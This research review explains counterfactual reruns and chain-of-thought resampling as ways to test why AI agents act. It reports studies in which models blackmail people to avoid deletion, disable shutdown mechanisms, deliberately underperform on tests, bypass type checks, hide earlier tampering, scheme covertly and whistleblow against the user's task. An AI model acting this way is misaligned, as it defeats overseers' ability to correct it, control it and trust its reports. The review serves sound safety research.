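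Fixed randomness can also mislead when the same token means different things in different contexts. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent in a text game that meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. In another scene, it meets a lion, and option 2 is to face it. A method that favours the original token makes the agent more likely to face the lion, although its earlier choice was cautious. Our reviewer would have the same problem if deleting the report renumbered a list of possible actions. Pona and colleagues therefore classify each action by its meaning, such as cautious or courageous, and carry that category over to the new situation instead of the token. Their method needs only samples from the model. Experts can define the categories, or a second language model can find them. For the copy, "asks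 for real customer records" would be a better category than "uses the copying tool".

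## What have reruns of AI decisions found?

The closest laboratory case to the copied customer table comes from *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), in which GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, had to find its way across a grid one square at a time. In some grids, a locked door blocked the route, and the agent had to fetch a key before it could reach its goal. Fetching the key is a preparatory action, since it achieves nothing until the agent gets to the door. The agent fetched the key in all 100 runs. The experimenters then removed the door, leaving the key useless. The agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, although it had been told to take as few steps as possible.

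Removing the door makes the key useless for the goal but leaves the goal in place. Because the agent always took the key when there was a door, the upper and lower limits on the probability of necessity are both 83%. This means that in about five out of six runs with a door, the agent would not have taken the key if the door had been absent.

### Why an action can outlast its use

Another use for the key cannot explain the remaining 17%, because the maze contained nothing else to use it on. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress, as in many games, and did not always suppress the association. This would be a habit. Training makes an action more likely in situations where it usually helps, and the agent then takes it even where it serves none of the agent's goals. Of the moves that did not follow a shortest route, 75% went towards the key.

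The experimenters removed the door, but the instructions still explained how keys and doors work, including that the agent must pick up the key before it can open a door. Some of the pickups may therefore have been preparation for a door that the model wrongly predicted. Rerunning the task without that passage would test this explanation. To test whether the agent picks up keys out of habit, the experimenters could give the key a meaningless name and see whether the agent still goes to it.

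In another set of grids, two equally short paths led to the goal, and a useless key lay on one of them. The agent took the key in 67.3% of runs. An agent with no preference for either path would have taken it in about half, and chance would rarely produce so large a difference in roughly 100 runs. Taking the key added no steps here, so even a weak habit could determine which path the agent took.

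Copying a table also takes little effort for an agent. If our agent still asked for the copy in 17% of reruns after the reviewer had deleted the report, it might only have a habit of making local copies before it starts work. Changing the outcomes should not affect such a habit, though the habit may weaken when the reviewer changes how the situation looks. If the agent had a hidden purpose, some change in the outcomes should affect how often it asks for the copy.

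### A decision with several reasons

An action may also persist because the agent had other reasons for it. Aditya and Gerson studied such a case with Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi's task was to improve an email asking investors to fund a surveillance company. The company's files included a legal review showing that a government security agency in Myanmar supplied 73% of the company's revenue and used its product to track the Rohingya, a persecuted minority. In 65% of runs, Kimi added a warning to the email, which Aditya and Gerson call whistleblowing. In other runs, it refused the task or improved the pitch without mentioning the client. DeepSeek v3.2 never whistleblew in the same situation.

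Aditya and Gerson read Kimi's reasoning for possible motives and then edited the files and instructions to remove or counter them.

| Change to the scenario | Whistleblowing rate |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| The legal review contains nothing worrying | 0% |
| The product tracks vehicles instead of people | 35% |
| The instructions no longer mention that the workflow is automated and rarely checked | 51% |
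| The legal review rules out any risk to investors | 54% |
| The legal review declares the operations lawful | 56% |
| A warning would probably ruin the company | 57% |
| The client is in Sweden instead of Myanmar | 59% |
| Several of these motives removed together | About 3% |

Having the product track vehicles, which removed the ethical content, had by far the largest effect of any edit aimed at a single motive. Based on the two rates, between 46% and 100% of the original warnings needed that content. But Kimi still blew the whistle in about a third of runs without it, and the rate came close to zero, at 3%, only when Aditya and Gerson removed several motives at once. That low rate is not very surprising, because a review without human rights abuses, legal trouble or danger to investors leaves little to warn anyone about.

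Some of the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance. Kimi gave 70 warnings in the original version, which implies about 108 runs. If the other versions had about as many runs, the margin of error for each comparison with the original is about 13 points. The difference for the ethical edit clearly exceeds this margin, and the difference for the edit about the automated workflow barely does.

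A strong reason can hide the effect of a weaker one, as happened with the client's country. Moving the client to Sweden made little difference in the original scenario, and it lowered the rate only from 18% to 13% after Aditya and Gerson had removed several other motives. Once they had also removed a cue that the email misrepresented the company, the same move cut the rate from 19% to 3%. The country apparently added little as a reason while Kimi could also object to the misrepresentation.

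Aditya and Gerson also changed the email's recipient but kept the surveillance the same. Kimi blew the whistle in 88% of runs when writing to the company's board, 65% for new investors and 56% for a company considering a takeover. The rate was 29% for a reporter, 23% for a regulator, 16% for an internal newsletter and 11% for landlords. An agent whose main aim was to stop the surveillance should have been likely to tell the reporter or the regulator. Aditya and Gerson conclude that Kimi was protecting recipients who were about to make a financial decision. When asked afterwards about the 70 warnings to investors, Kimi chose this explanation every time over the alternative that investors could hold the company to account.

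This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the edit that ruled out any risk to investors, which lowered the rate only to 54%. Kimi may not have believed the assurance, or may have thought that investors should know where the revenue came from even if they would not lose money. Changing the recipient also changes the relevance of the information, not just the financial stake. A landlord has less use for the information than a board member does, so Kimi may have left it out for that reason.

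The reasons Kimi gave most often were not the ones with the largest effects. When it had to attach a note explaining its changes to the email, 100% of the notes in whistleblowing runs mentioned protecting investors, 97% mentioned legal compliance and 84% mentioned ethical concerns. Yet removing the ethical content had about three times the effect of the edits aimed at investors' risk or the law. A note can list every reason without showing how much each one mattered. When Aditya and Gerson asked Kimi to rank its motives after the run, it most often put human rights first and legal compliance second, which agrees better with the reruns. An approver might therefore learn more by asking an agent to rank its reasons than to list them.

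Even a careful result from one scenario may not hold in another. Declaring the operations lawful reduced whistleblowing by 9 percentage points in the Myanmar case. In a variant where the government used the surveillance to relocate people and build infrastructure, a similar general statement reduced it by 29 points, from 62% to 33%. Aditya and Gerson are unsure why the effects differed.

### Goals switched on and off in hundreds of scenarios

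Larger experiments can show whether goals affect behaviour across many situations, though they reveal less about any single action. In *SchemeArena*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) built 400 scenarios in which an agent has an ordinary task, such as auditing a bank's computer security, and the tools to do it. In one version, the instructions also give the agent a long-term goal, such as making sure the bank keeps using it. An AI judge read each agent's reasoning and actions and labelled the run as scheming if the agent secretly pursued an aim that conflicted with its task.

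The judge found scheming in 74% to 81% of runs with the goal, depending on the model, and in 22% to 32% of runs without it. Threatening the agent with bad consequences for failure, without giving it a goal, raised the rate by only 2 to 8 percentage points. If the judge's labels are right, at least 57% of each model's scheming runs with a goal depended on that goal.

The way Ruan and colleagues chose their scenarios probably exaggerates the difference. They tested candidate scenarios with both the goal and a hint encouraging the agent to pursue it, and kept those in which at least one model schemed. Some scenarios will have passed partly by luck or because they suited that particular combination of goal and hint, so almost any change to them, including removing the goal, would tend to lower the rate of scheming.

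The judge is another source of doubt. In a check against human annotators, it flagged every run that people had labelled as scheming, and its accuracy and precision (the share of flagged runs that were actually scheming) were both 83.03%. With no scheming runs missed, those two figures can be equal and below 100% only if the judge also flagged every innocent run. The check therefore gives no evidence that the judge can recognise innocent behaviour, and false alarms may account for some of the scheming it found in runs without a goal.

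Agents may also pursue a goal in their instructions because they regard it as part of the job. The experiment is therefore a fair comparison for our reviewer, since the report was also an assigned task, but it is weaker evidence about goals that a model acquired in training.

### The UK study of twelve factors

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tried to avoid this kind of selection in *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026). They studied unsanctioned behaviour, meaning actions that an agent takes on its own and that violate norms or people's intentions. In one environment, for example, an assistant that sorts a chief executive's messages can suppress one that recommends discontinuing the assistant. At first the agents almost never misbehaved, so the researchers adjusted the environments until the agents did. But they tested each adjustment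 on random combinations of conditions and randomly chosen models, to avoid tuning the environments to the one combination they expected to produce misbehaviour.

They varied 12 factors. Six were strategic, in that they should matter to an agent that pursues a goal: whether it has a stated goal, whether that goal conflicts with what people in the scenario want, whether anyone threatens to replace it, whether people will review its actions, whether its action would work, and whether its reasoning is private. The other six included instructions to act independently or to avoid misaligned behaviour, the amount of irrelevant material, and the date. The software chose a value for each factor at random, independently of the rest. After 628,653 runs with 23 models in 11 environments, the researchers fitted this formula:

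odds of unsanctioned behaviour = exp(b + c₁(F₁) + c₂(F₂) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂))

F₁ to F₁₂ are the values of the 12 factors, and each c is the contribution of one factor. The number b allows for some models misbehaving more than others and some environments making misbehaviour easier. The odds are the probability that the behaviour occurs divided by the probability that it does not. Because the contributions add up inside the exponential, each factor multiplies the odds by some amount.

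UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* found that a stated goal and a goal conflict were the strongest strategic factors, each changing the odds of unsanctioned behaviour by a factor of roughly 1.5. If an agent misbehaves in 20% of runs without the goal (odds of 1 to 4), multiplying the odds by 1.5 raises the rate to about 27%. The goals in SchemeArena multiplied the odds of scheming by between 6 and 16. Selection may explain part of this gap. The goals also differed, since SchemeArena's often favoured covert behaviour directly, while the UK researchers used broad aims such as global coordination or concrete business results.

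When a stated goal or a goal conflict clearly changed how often a model misbehaved in an environment, it increased misbehaviour 92% of the time. But part of the effect came from one environment, in which a user asks an assistant to send an email opposing a purchase of computer chips, and failing to send it counts as unsanctioned behaviour. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models almost always complied when there was no goal conflict. When there was one, they often asked the user to confirm first, which may have been reasonable caution. After Järviniemi and colleagues excluded this environment and three others where the behaviour could have an innocent explanation, goals had much smaller effects on the more capable half of the models.

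The factor most relevant to purpose is whether the action would work. In some runs, for instance, the agent learned that a second person was checking the same transcripts, so a false report would probably achieve nothing. An agent that misbehaves to bring about an outcome should do so less often when it cannot succeed, but changing this factor had only a small effect. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as some evidence that consequences did not strongly drive the misbehaviour, and that more conspicuous features of the story did. They add that the clues that the action would fail were subtle, whereas goal conflicts often took up several paragraphs, so the models may have missed them.

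Strategic and non-strategic factors each explained about half of the predictable variation in behaviour. Among the non-strategic factors, instructions to avoid misaligned behaviour and instructions about acting independently had the largest effects. Changing the date had little effect and rephrasing the user's request had almost none, which supports using these changes as control edits. Adding more irrelevant material was less neutral because it increased misbehaviour in Anthropic's models and reduced it in Meta's.

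A goal could have these effects without being the agent's purpose. UK AISI points out that a goal conflict might lead a model to delete more messages because deletion serves its goal, or because the conflict makes it more likely to notice that it can. In *Methodology for inferring propensities of LLMs*, a member of the team acknowledges that the study falls short of the explicit models of AI decision-making needed to tell such explanations apart.

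### Edits that changed the first reading

The experiments with the maze, the investors' email and SchemeArena mainly changed what the agent wanted or what its action could achieve. Other experiments left a goal or threat in place and changed an instruction. Some of these changes showed that the obvious explanation of an action was wrong.

Models working through maths problems disabled the mechanism that would have shut them down, even when instructed to allow shutdown. This looked like self-preservation. Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that the instructions left it unclear whether finishing the problems or allowing shutdown took priority. When they specified that allowing shutdown came first, the models stopped resisting it.

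That edit changed the wording, so it shows that the resistance depended on ambiguous instructions. It does not rule out self-preservation, because a model that preferred to keep running might still obey an unambiguous order. A more direct test would keep the ambiguous instructions but change the outcome, so that the mechanism ended the maths session without shutting down the model. If the model disabled the mechanism just as often, it was probably trying to finish the problems.

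Reruns of a blackmail scenario had a similar result. Claude Opus 4.1 learned that people planned to delete it, and it blackmailed someone in 86% of runs. Hopman and colleagues then removed one instruction, which told the model to consider what its situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. The rate fell to 18%, although the threat of deletion remained. The instruction was therefore necessary for at least 79% of the blackmail.

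This sentence is harder to classify than the clarification about shutdown because it assigned no new goal but directed the model's attention to its goals and the threat to them. The model may have blackmailed people to avoid deletion in both versions, and just thought of doing so more often with the prompt. Removing the threat would test that. Separately, Macar and colleagues resampled sentences within the reasoning and found that those about self-preservation hardly affected blackmail. The UK researchers used nearly the same sentence as one of five instructions about how to reason. Averaged over their models and environments, those instructions were not among the four factors with the largest effects, so the drop from 86% to 18% may be specific to that scenario.

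In the case of Kimi K2 Thinking, the model that bypassed a type check instead of fixing the errors, investigators reduced the number of errors without changing a goal or the wording. Kimi bypassed the check less and less often as the number fell. Its reasoning contained excuses, such as "My approach is more proper than the user's", which could suggest an honest disagreement about how to do the job, but such a disagreement should not depend on the number of errors. A graded edit like this is also less likely to mislead than a single deletion, because an unintended side effect would have to grow in step with the number of errors.

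In another case from Aditya and Gerson, DeepSeek R1 found a note in which an earlier instance of itself admitted to replacing the questions in a maths test with easy ones, to keep the results from being used for autonomous weapons. Asked whether it had noticed anything suspicious, R1 hid the tampering in 46.9% of runs. The rate fell to 7.4% when the note said a whistleblowing developer had done the tampering for the same reason, so R1 was apparently trying to be consistent with its earlier self, not just acting on concern about weapons. The reason still mattered, since R1 hid the tampering in only 1 of 86 runs when the earlier instance had done it for fun. An agent that keeps a memory may likewise carry out a plan from an earlier cycle partly because it wrote the plan itself.

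### The dispute over o3

Investigators can also disagree about what an edit shows. In the maths test on which R1 deliberately underperformed, the documentation warned that a model scoring above 50% in arithmetic would not be deployed and would lose its knowledge of the subject. R1 underperformed in 60.5% of runs, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did so in 31.6%. Aditya and Gerson suspected that the models thought the user wanted a low score.

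Aditya and Gerson tried to remove this confusion without telling the models to do well. One set of edits deleted the user's remark about wanting to see whether the model could be deployed, lengthened the documentation and marked the warning as a comment for developers. Another edit moved the warning to a log of past changes, with a note that the policy still applied but that models were not supposed to see it. Underperformance fell to 4.2% for R1 and to zero for o3. Aditya and Gerson wrote that ambiguous instructions fully explained both models' behaviour.

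Bronson Schoen, who had led an earlier and more extensive study of o3 in a similar test, disagreed about o3. Schoen's team had varied the threatened consequence of a high score. The model underperformed when the consequence was that it wouldn't be deployed or would lose knowledge, but not when it was an unrelated control. If o3 had merely taken any warning about high scores as a request for a low one, it should have underperformed in the control cases too.

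One author replied that the user's remark about deployment could explain the difference. The remark conflicts with a warning only if the warning is about deployment, so only then would o3 have reason to think the user wanted a low score. Schoen then produced results for prompts without the remark. With many of these prompts, o3 still underperformed when the consequences affected its deployment or knowledge, and it showed no significant underperformance in the control cases. The same author accepted that this answered the objection.

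The author and Schoen still disagreed about the edits that had brought o3's underperformance to zero. The author considered them good evidence of confusion, because the team had designed them for R1 and applied them to o3 without searching for a version that worked. Schoen thought that some combination of edits can almost always make misbehaviour disappear, and would not be reassured by such a result if a company caught a model underperforming in real use. Schoen argued that models often conclude in their reasoning that the user wanted whatever they were inclined to do, so investigators who readily accept confusion as an explanation will miss real cases of misalignment.

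The author and Schoen disagree less than the original claim suggests. The author withdrew the claim that confusion fully explained o3's behaviour, saying the evidence was consistent with it but far from conclusive. The author stood by the finding for R1. Schoen claimed only that o3 was at least partly trying to avoid the consequences, which the author considered plausible.

The two sets of results are also compatible. Aditya and Gerson's edits changed wording, and show that o3 underperformed only when it could believe that the user might approve. Schoen's edits changed a goal, and show that o3 used this uncertainty mainly when it had something to lose. The consequences could have been o3's motive for underperforming, with the ambiguity as its excuse. Aditya and Gerson make the same distinction between factors that motivate an action and factors that enable it in their study of the investors'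 email.

Our reviewer could run into the same problem by adding a rule to cycle 2's context that nobody may keep customer data after their access ends. The agent might then stop requesting a copy, whether it had misunderstood the policy or had hoped to get around it. To tell the two apart, the reviewer would have to leave the policy vague and change what the agent stood to gain from the copy.

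## Can reruns show whether a stated reason was the real one?

The reruns described so far test for a goal that the reviewer suspects, but a reviewer can also test the reason the agent gave. One way is to remove that reason from the model's chain of thought, let the model continue, and see whether it still takes the action. Another is to use the reason to predict what the model would do in a slightly different situation, then rerun the model in that situation to check the prediction.

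### Taking a sentence out of the reasoning

In *Thought Branches*, Macar and colleagues tested whether the reasons models wrote down before committing blackmail contributed to it. The model plays Alex, an AI assistant at a consulting firm. It learns from company emails that Kyle, the chief technology officer, is about to wipe it, and that he is having an affair. Before threatening Kyle, models often wrote sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations".

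The team collected 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models. For each sentence, they deleted it and everything after it, then let the model continue from the remaining text 100 times. Another model sorted the endings into six types, ranging from explicit blackmail to accepting the shutdown. It also labelled each sentence by its function, such as assessing the situation, spotting leverage, planning or self-preservation.

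In some reruns, the model simply wrote the same thought again in other words. The team therefore counted only reruns in which the new sentence differed in meaning from the old one, as judged by a program that turns sentences into numbers and compares them. They then calculated how far the outcomes had shifted:

importance = Σ q(o) × log[q(o) / p(o)]

Here p(o) is the share of runs that end in outcome o with the original sentence, and q(o) is the share with a different sentence in its place. The sum covers all outcomes. Suppose there are only two outcomes, and the model commits blackmail in 60% of runs with the original sentence and 40% with the replacement. The importance is then 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.6) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.08. If the rate falls only to 57%, the importance is about 0.002.

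All types of sentence seemed about equally important by this measure. But the measure's weakness is that an idea can disappear from the model's text and reappear a few sentences later.

### Why removed ideas come back

Deleting a sentence from a model's reasoning leaves in place whatever led the model to write it. If a researcher deletes Alex's thought that the affair gives it leverage over Kyle, the emails about the affair are still in Alex's context, so it will probably have the thought again.

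Macar and colleagues measured how persistently a deleted idea returns. After deleting a sentence and resampling, they looked for a similar sentence anywhere in the new text. If they found one, they resampled from that point, and they repeated this until no similar sentence appeared. They call the number of rounds an idea survives its resilience. Self-preservation sentences had the lowest resilience in all four models, at roughly one to four rounds.

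The team then recalculated importance using only reruns in which the idea never returned. Self-preservation sentences scored about 0.001 to 0.003, which means that removing one changed the probability of any outcome by less than 4 percentage points on average. Sentences in which the model planned the threat, such as a proposal to email Kyle about exposing his affair, scored higher. The labelling rules counted plans that stressed survival as self-preservation, so the low scores cover those plans as well as simple statements about survival.

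The higher score for planning is weaker evidence of influence than it looks. A model that decides against blackmail has no reason to write a plan for it, so reruns without a plan would contain few threats even if writing the plan had no influence. Choosing reruns by what the model wrote later creates this link. It probably exaggerates the importance of self-preservation sentences too, since a model that accepts its shutdown has less reason to write about survival. Their score is very low despite this probable exaggeration, which makes it more convincing evidence that they had little influence.

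### Why handwritten replacements work less well

Investigators can also insert a new thought, for instance to see whether a doubt would have stopped the blackmail. Macar and colleagues tried six kinds of sentence that might discourage a threat, including doubts, ethical concerns and suggestions to pause. They wrote some themselves and took others from different models or from other runs of the same model. These sentences were off-policy, meaning the model would probably not have written them at that point. To get on-policy text, the team had the model produce many possible next sentences and kept those with the intended meaning.

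The off-policy sentences hardly changed how often the models committed blackmail or, in a related scenario, blew the whistle. The on-policy sentences had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the behaviour.

Two examples suggest why. In one run, the model noted that only Kyle could start the wipe, and the team then inserted the handwritten sentence "Actually, I'm not sure about this". The model carried on discussing Kyle's keycard. In another run, the model speculated that Kyle's lover might have his passcode, and the on-policy replacement was "However, that's speculative". The model then dropped the idea and considered writing to the board instead. The on-policy sentence was an objection to the thought before it, while the handwritten one expressed only general doubt.

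In the blackmail scenario, the models ignored on-policy sentences less often than handwritten ones in the text that immediately followed (11.4% compared with 24.5%), but in maths problems they ignored on-policy sentences more often (32.3% compared with 9.2%). Macar and colleagues suggest that a correction in maths depends less on its context.

To find out whether the thought of faster tests led the agent to request the customer table, a reviewer should therefore resample the agent at the sentence stating that thought until it produces a different one, such as that the live database is fast enough. This is better than writing a replacement by hand.

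### Influences spread over many sentences

Some influences are never stated in the reasoning, so there is no sentence to remove. To study such an influence, Macar and colleagues gave a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B, multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a certain wrong answer. They found 40 questions on which the hint raised the rate of that answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each, they picked a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

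The researchers then copied the reasoning from a hinted run into a prompt without the hint. They started with only the first sentence and had the model complete the response 100 times, then repeated this with the first two sentences, and so on. The more of the reasoning they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The rate usually rose gradually instead of jumping at one sentence. The hint had influenced many small choices, such as which facts to recall and whether to reconsider. For example, models given the hint wrote "Wait" 30% less often.

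If the note about the report had nudged our agent in this way, a reviewer looking for a single false sentence might not find one. Each step of the agent's reasoning about tests might look reasonable, and removing any one step might change little. But the reviewer could insert the reasoning from cycle 2 into a context without the report. If the agent then asked for the copy more often than when it reasoned from scratch in that context, the old reasoning would have carried some of the report's influence.

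Macar and colleagues found a similar pattern in hiring decisions. They had Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, decide whether to interview candidates for an IT job, using the same CVs under names that suggested different ethnicities and genders. They generated 500 chains of thought for each version, resampled once from every sentence, and grouped similar sentences to estimate their effects. On average, differences in which sentences the model wrote accounted for 77.5% of the gap between its decisions for Black women and White men. Models almost never mention such biases in their reasoning.

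The CV experiment also shows that a sentence can accompany a decision without influencing it. "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a rejection 99% of the time but had almost no effect on the decision, because the earlier reasoning had already determined it. A sentence can also influence a decision without stating a reason for it. "But the question is whether to interview" is not a reason to favour the candidate, yet it made acceptance more likely, by 4.9 percentage points for one CV, apparently because it restated that the decision was only about offering an interview.

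### When written reasoning changes an action

Removing a reason from the text is informative only if the agent's action depends on the text. *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, from October 2026, tested this with GPT-OSS-20B, the model that fetched keys in a maze in the previous section. The experimenters combined the map from one decision with part of the reasoning from another decision that had ended in a different move, and forced the model to choose a move. On average, the model gave a probability of 60% to 67% to the move that matched the inserted reasoning, and 13% to 17% to the move it had originally made on that map.

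In another experiment, researchers added a sentence stating that the model's second-choice move was correct. How often this changed the model's preferred move depended on how likely the model already was to make the move it eventually chose.

| Probability of the eventual move before the insertion | Share of cases that switched to the suggested move |
|---|---|
| Below 70% | 100% |
| 70% to 85% | 92.5% |
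| 85% to 95% | 90% |
| 95% or more | 62.5% |

These effects are stronger than the effects of off-policy sentences on blackmail, but the two setups differed. In the maze, the inserted sentence named a move and the model had to answer at once. In the blackmail scenario, the sentences were vaguer and the model could go on reasoning, which gave it a chance to ignore or overrule them. A reviewer who wants to know what an agent would have done should let it finish reasoning.

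The experimenters also forced an answer at many points in the reasoning to see when the model settled on a move. Typically, its preferred move stopped changing about halfway through. When the model did write down its choice, its preference had nearly always stabilised earlier, by a median of 523 tokens. So a reason near the end of a chain of thought may have had little effect because the agent had already decided. However, a contrary sentence could still reverse the preference.

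Other agents also follow their written reasoning to some extent. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) studied two small models that had to move files without touching locked ones, while background events kept changing the locks. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file, compared with about 2% when it reasoned before each action. Filler text of the same length did not produce this benefit. When Mouseli and Moayedi replaced the models' reasoning with reasoning written for a history in which one lock was different, the models acted on it even though their own history contradicted it.

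Training can weaken this dependence. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) reports an experiment on 400 pairs of possible actions in a simulated household. The original model followed a plausible but wrong argument for the worse action in 81.75% of cases, compared with 28.25% after training in evaluating actions. If an agent trained this way ignores a bad argument inserted by a reviewer, this may show only that the agent recognises bad arguments.

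For some systems, the written reasoning may be a poor guide to the action. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) describes a robot whose developers had used training to strengthen the link between its reasoning and its movements. When the experimenters changed statements in its reasoning about the object, its position or the next step, the gripper did not move in the intended direction. The largest average change in how closely the gripper approached the target was 1.3 millimetres.

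### What it means if nothing changes

If removing a sentence changes nothing, the sentence probably had little influence at that point. The motive it names may still have influenced the action in some other way.

In the blackmail scenario, Alex had already learned from the emails that Kyle was about to delete it. The prompt also included the instruction about the model's goals, and removing that instruction had sharply reduced blackmail in Claude Opus 4.1. A further sentence about survival may have added nothing new. To find out whether the prospect of deletion drove the blackmail, the team would have had to remove the planned deletion from the emails.

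Macar and colleagues describe their result as a null finding, not definitive evidence about self-preservation in current models. Their method covers only the text a model writes, which may differ from its internal processing. They still consider the result suggestive, because models often need to write out their goals and conclusions to make a complicated decision. If turning a model's attention to its own survival does not change what it does, survival is less likely to be the reason for its action.

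In the running example, suppose the agent wrote in cycle 2, "A local copy would make the nightly tests faster". It asks for the copy in 62% of reruns that keep this sentence and in 60% of reruns where the idea never appears. The sentence made little difference, but speed could still be the agent's real reason. The agent's context still includes the fact that the tests take 50 minutes, so it did not need to spell the reason out.

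Now suppose the rate falls to 20% instead. The thought about speed then seems to have helped cause the request, but the agent's purpose may still have been the report. An agent inclined to keep the data might ask for them only after finding a respectable argument, so removing the argument would stop that agent too. The reviewer therefore has to change the facts about the tests as well as the sentence about them.

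### Using a reason to make predictions

Someone who knows why a model did something should be better able to predict what it will do when the situation changes. Researchers can therefore test an explanation by checking whether it helps an observer predict the model's behaviour in related situations. They call this test counterfactual simulatability.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, applied it to 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. The models answered yes-or-no questions from seven datasets, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was likely to leave, and explained their answers. The team made 7,000 pairs of similar cases, each pair drawn from the same dataset and usually differing in at most two features, such as the patient's age.

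Five other models then had to predict the answer to the second case. They knew the original question and answer, and they made one prediction with the explanation and one without it. Because there is less room for improvement when predictions are already good, Mayne and colleagues measured the gain as a share of the greatest possible improvement:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

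For example, if explanations raise observers' accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. A gain of 100% would mean perfect predictions, and a negative gain would mean the explanations misled the observers.

The gain ranged from 11% to 37% across the 18 models. In absolute terms, the explanations improved accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Among the datasets, the gain was largest for one on diabetes, at 42.8%, and smallest for one on moral dilemmas, at 6%. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran a similar test in which both people and models made the predictions. Mayne and colleagues report that its results were also positive.

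However, between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading them. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the team swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The principle had sounded like a complete reason, but the model did not follow it when doing so would have killed the women.

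An explanation can also help observers predict a model's behavior without revealing anything about the model that wrote it. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The gain in observers' predictions fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family, and fell even less for the other families. Models explained themselves slightly better than other models could, but most of the benefit came from reasons that another model could supply. "Faster tests" may likewise help a reviewer predict some of the agent's requests only because it is a common reason for wanting a copy.

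If the new situations differ too much from the original, observers also need to know what else the model believes. Mayne and colleagues cite the example of a model that says a hummingbird weighs more than a pea and explains that it compared their weights. This explanation does not help anyone predict whether the model thinks a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill. The questions in their own study also gave the models no clear incentive to hide their reasons, and an average over thousands of cases is weak evidence about a single suspicious one.

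### Testing explanations of unexpected behaviour

Behaviour that needs investigating is usually less clear-cut than a yes-or-no question about a patient. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) presents CHIVE, a system that finds unexpected behaviour in ordinary use and tests possible explanations. It runs a model 30 times on each of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots. An AI investigator reads the responses and picks out surprising ones. It then runs 5 to 15 experiments on each behaviour, editing the prompt, resampling the responses and measuring how much the behaviour's frequency changes. Finally, an AI judge scores how well the experiments support the explanation. One investigation costs roughly $1 to $2, excluding the cost of running the model under study.

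In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B had to explain a program containing a function that picks random numbers and has two inputs named "max" and "min". In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma wrongly described "max" as the upper limit of the result. When the investigator changed only the input names, to "a" and "b", the error occurred in 1 of 30 responses. It occurred about 57% of the time with the names "upper" and "lower", which supports the explanation that names suggesting a range mislead the model. The investigator also ruled out other explanations by, for example, removing the surrounding code, which made no real difference.

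CHIVE also found cases where the model's stated reason was wrong or incomplete. When asked to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, Qwen3-8B picked *Phineas and Ferb* every time. In its reasoning, it explained that the show had been a big hit. But the show was first on the list, and when the investigator moved it to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses. The show was equally famous in either position, so its fame alone did not explain the choice, though it might have played a part. The investigator could test that by putting an obscure show first.

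Karvonen and colleagues then checked whether tools that read a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text, could replace such experiments. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a claim that a certain edit would change the behaviour substantially, and asked how likely the claim was to be true. In some conditions, Opus could also use one of three tools. Activation oracles answer questions about activations, natural-language autoencoders describe them in words, and sparse autoencoders break them into labelled features.

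The score was the probability that Opus rated a random true claim above a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5. For Gemma, Opus scored 0.814 with the transcript alone and between 0.808 and 0.812 with the tools. The tools often detected both the edited feature and the behaviour, but hardly ever the connection between them. The natural-language autoencoder produced an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 claims about edits that had changed the behaviour.

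In a summary on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on such tools are only suggestive and ideally need experimental confirmation. They acknowledge that most of their examples were simple mistakes, and that the tools may work better on more sophisticated behaviour, such as deceiving a grader. The tools can also provide evidence about what a model represented internally, which is separate from what caused its action.

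### Can models learn to predict their own changes?

If a model could reliably predict how an edit would affect its behavior, a reviewer could ask it whether it would still seek the copy if there were no report. This would be much quicker than rerunning the model hundreds of times.

Karvonen and colleagues trained two models on the results of CHIVE's experiments. Each model saw one of its own responses and had to answer yes or no when asked if a given edit would substantially change the behaviour. The training carried over to questions with hints, though it had included none. Before training, Qwen3-8B always answered that removing a user's opinion would change its verdict. After training, it gave this answer in 82% of the cases where the opinion mattered and 9% of those where it did not. But Qwen3.5-397B, a much larger model, still recognised only 11% of the cases where the opinion mattered.

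Training the models to explain their behaviour in their own words worked less well. Before this training, their explanations did not help other models predict the results of edits, whereas the explanations that Mayne and colleagues studied did. Afterwards, the explanations helped weaker observer models but misled stronger ones with specific, confident claims that were often wrong. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their results may differ from Mayne and colleagues' because of the tasks, since a classification based on a few listed features is easier to explain than an odd response to an open-ended request.

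It is also unclear whether models trained in this way examine themselves or just learn facts about how they tend to behave. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on data about themselves and each other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own, which suggests that they had only learned facts about behaviour.

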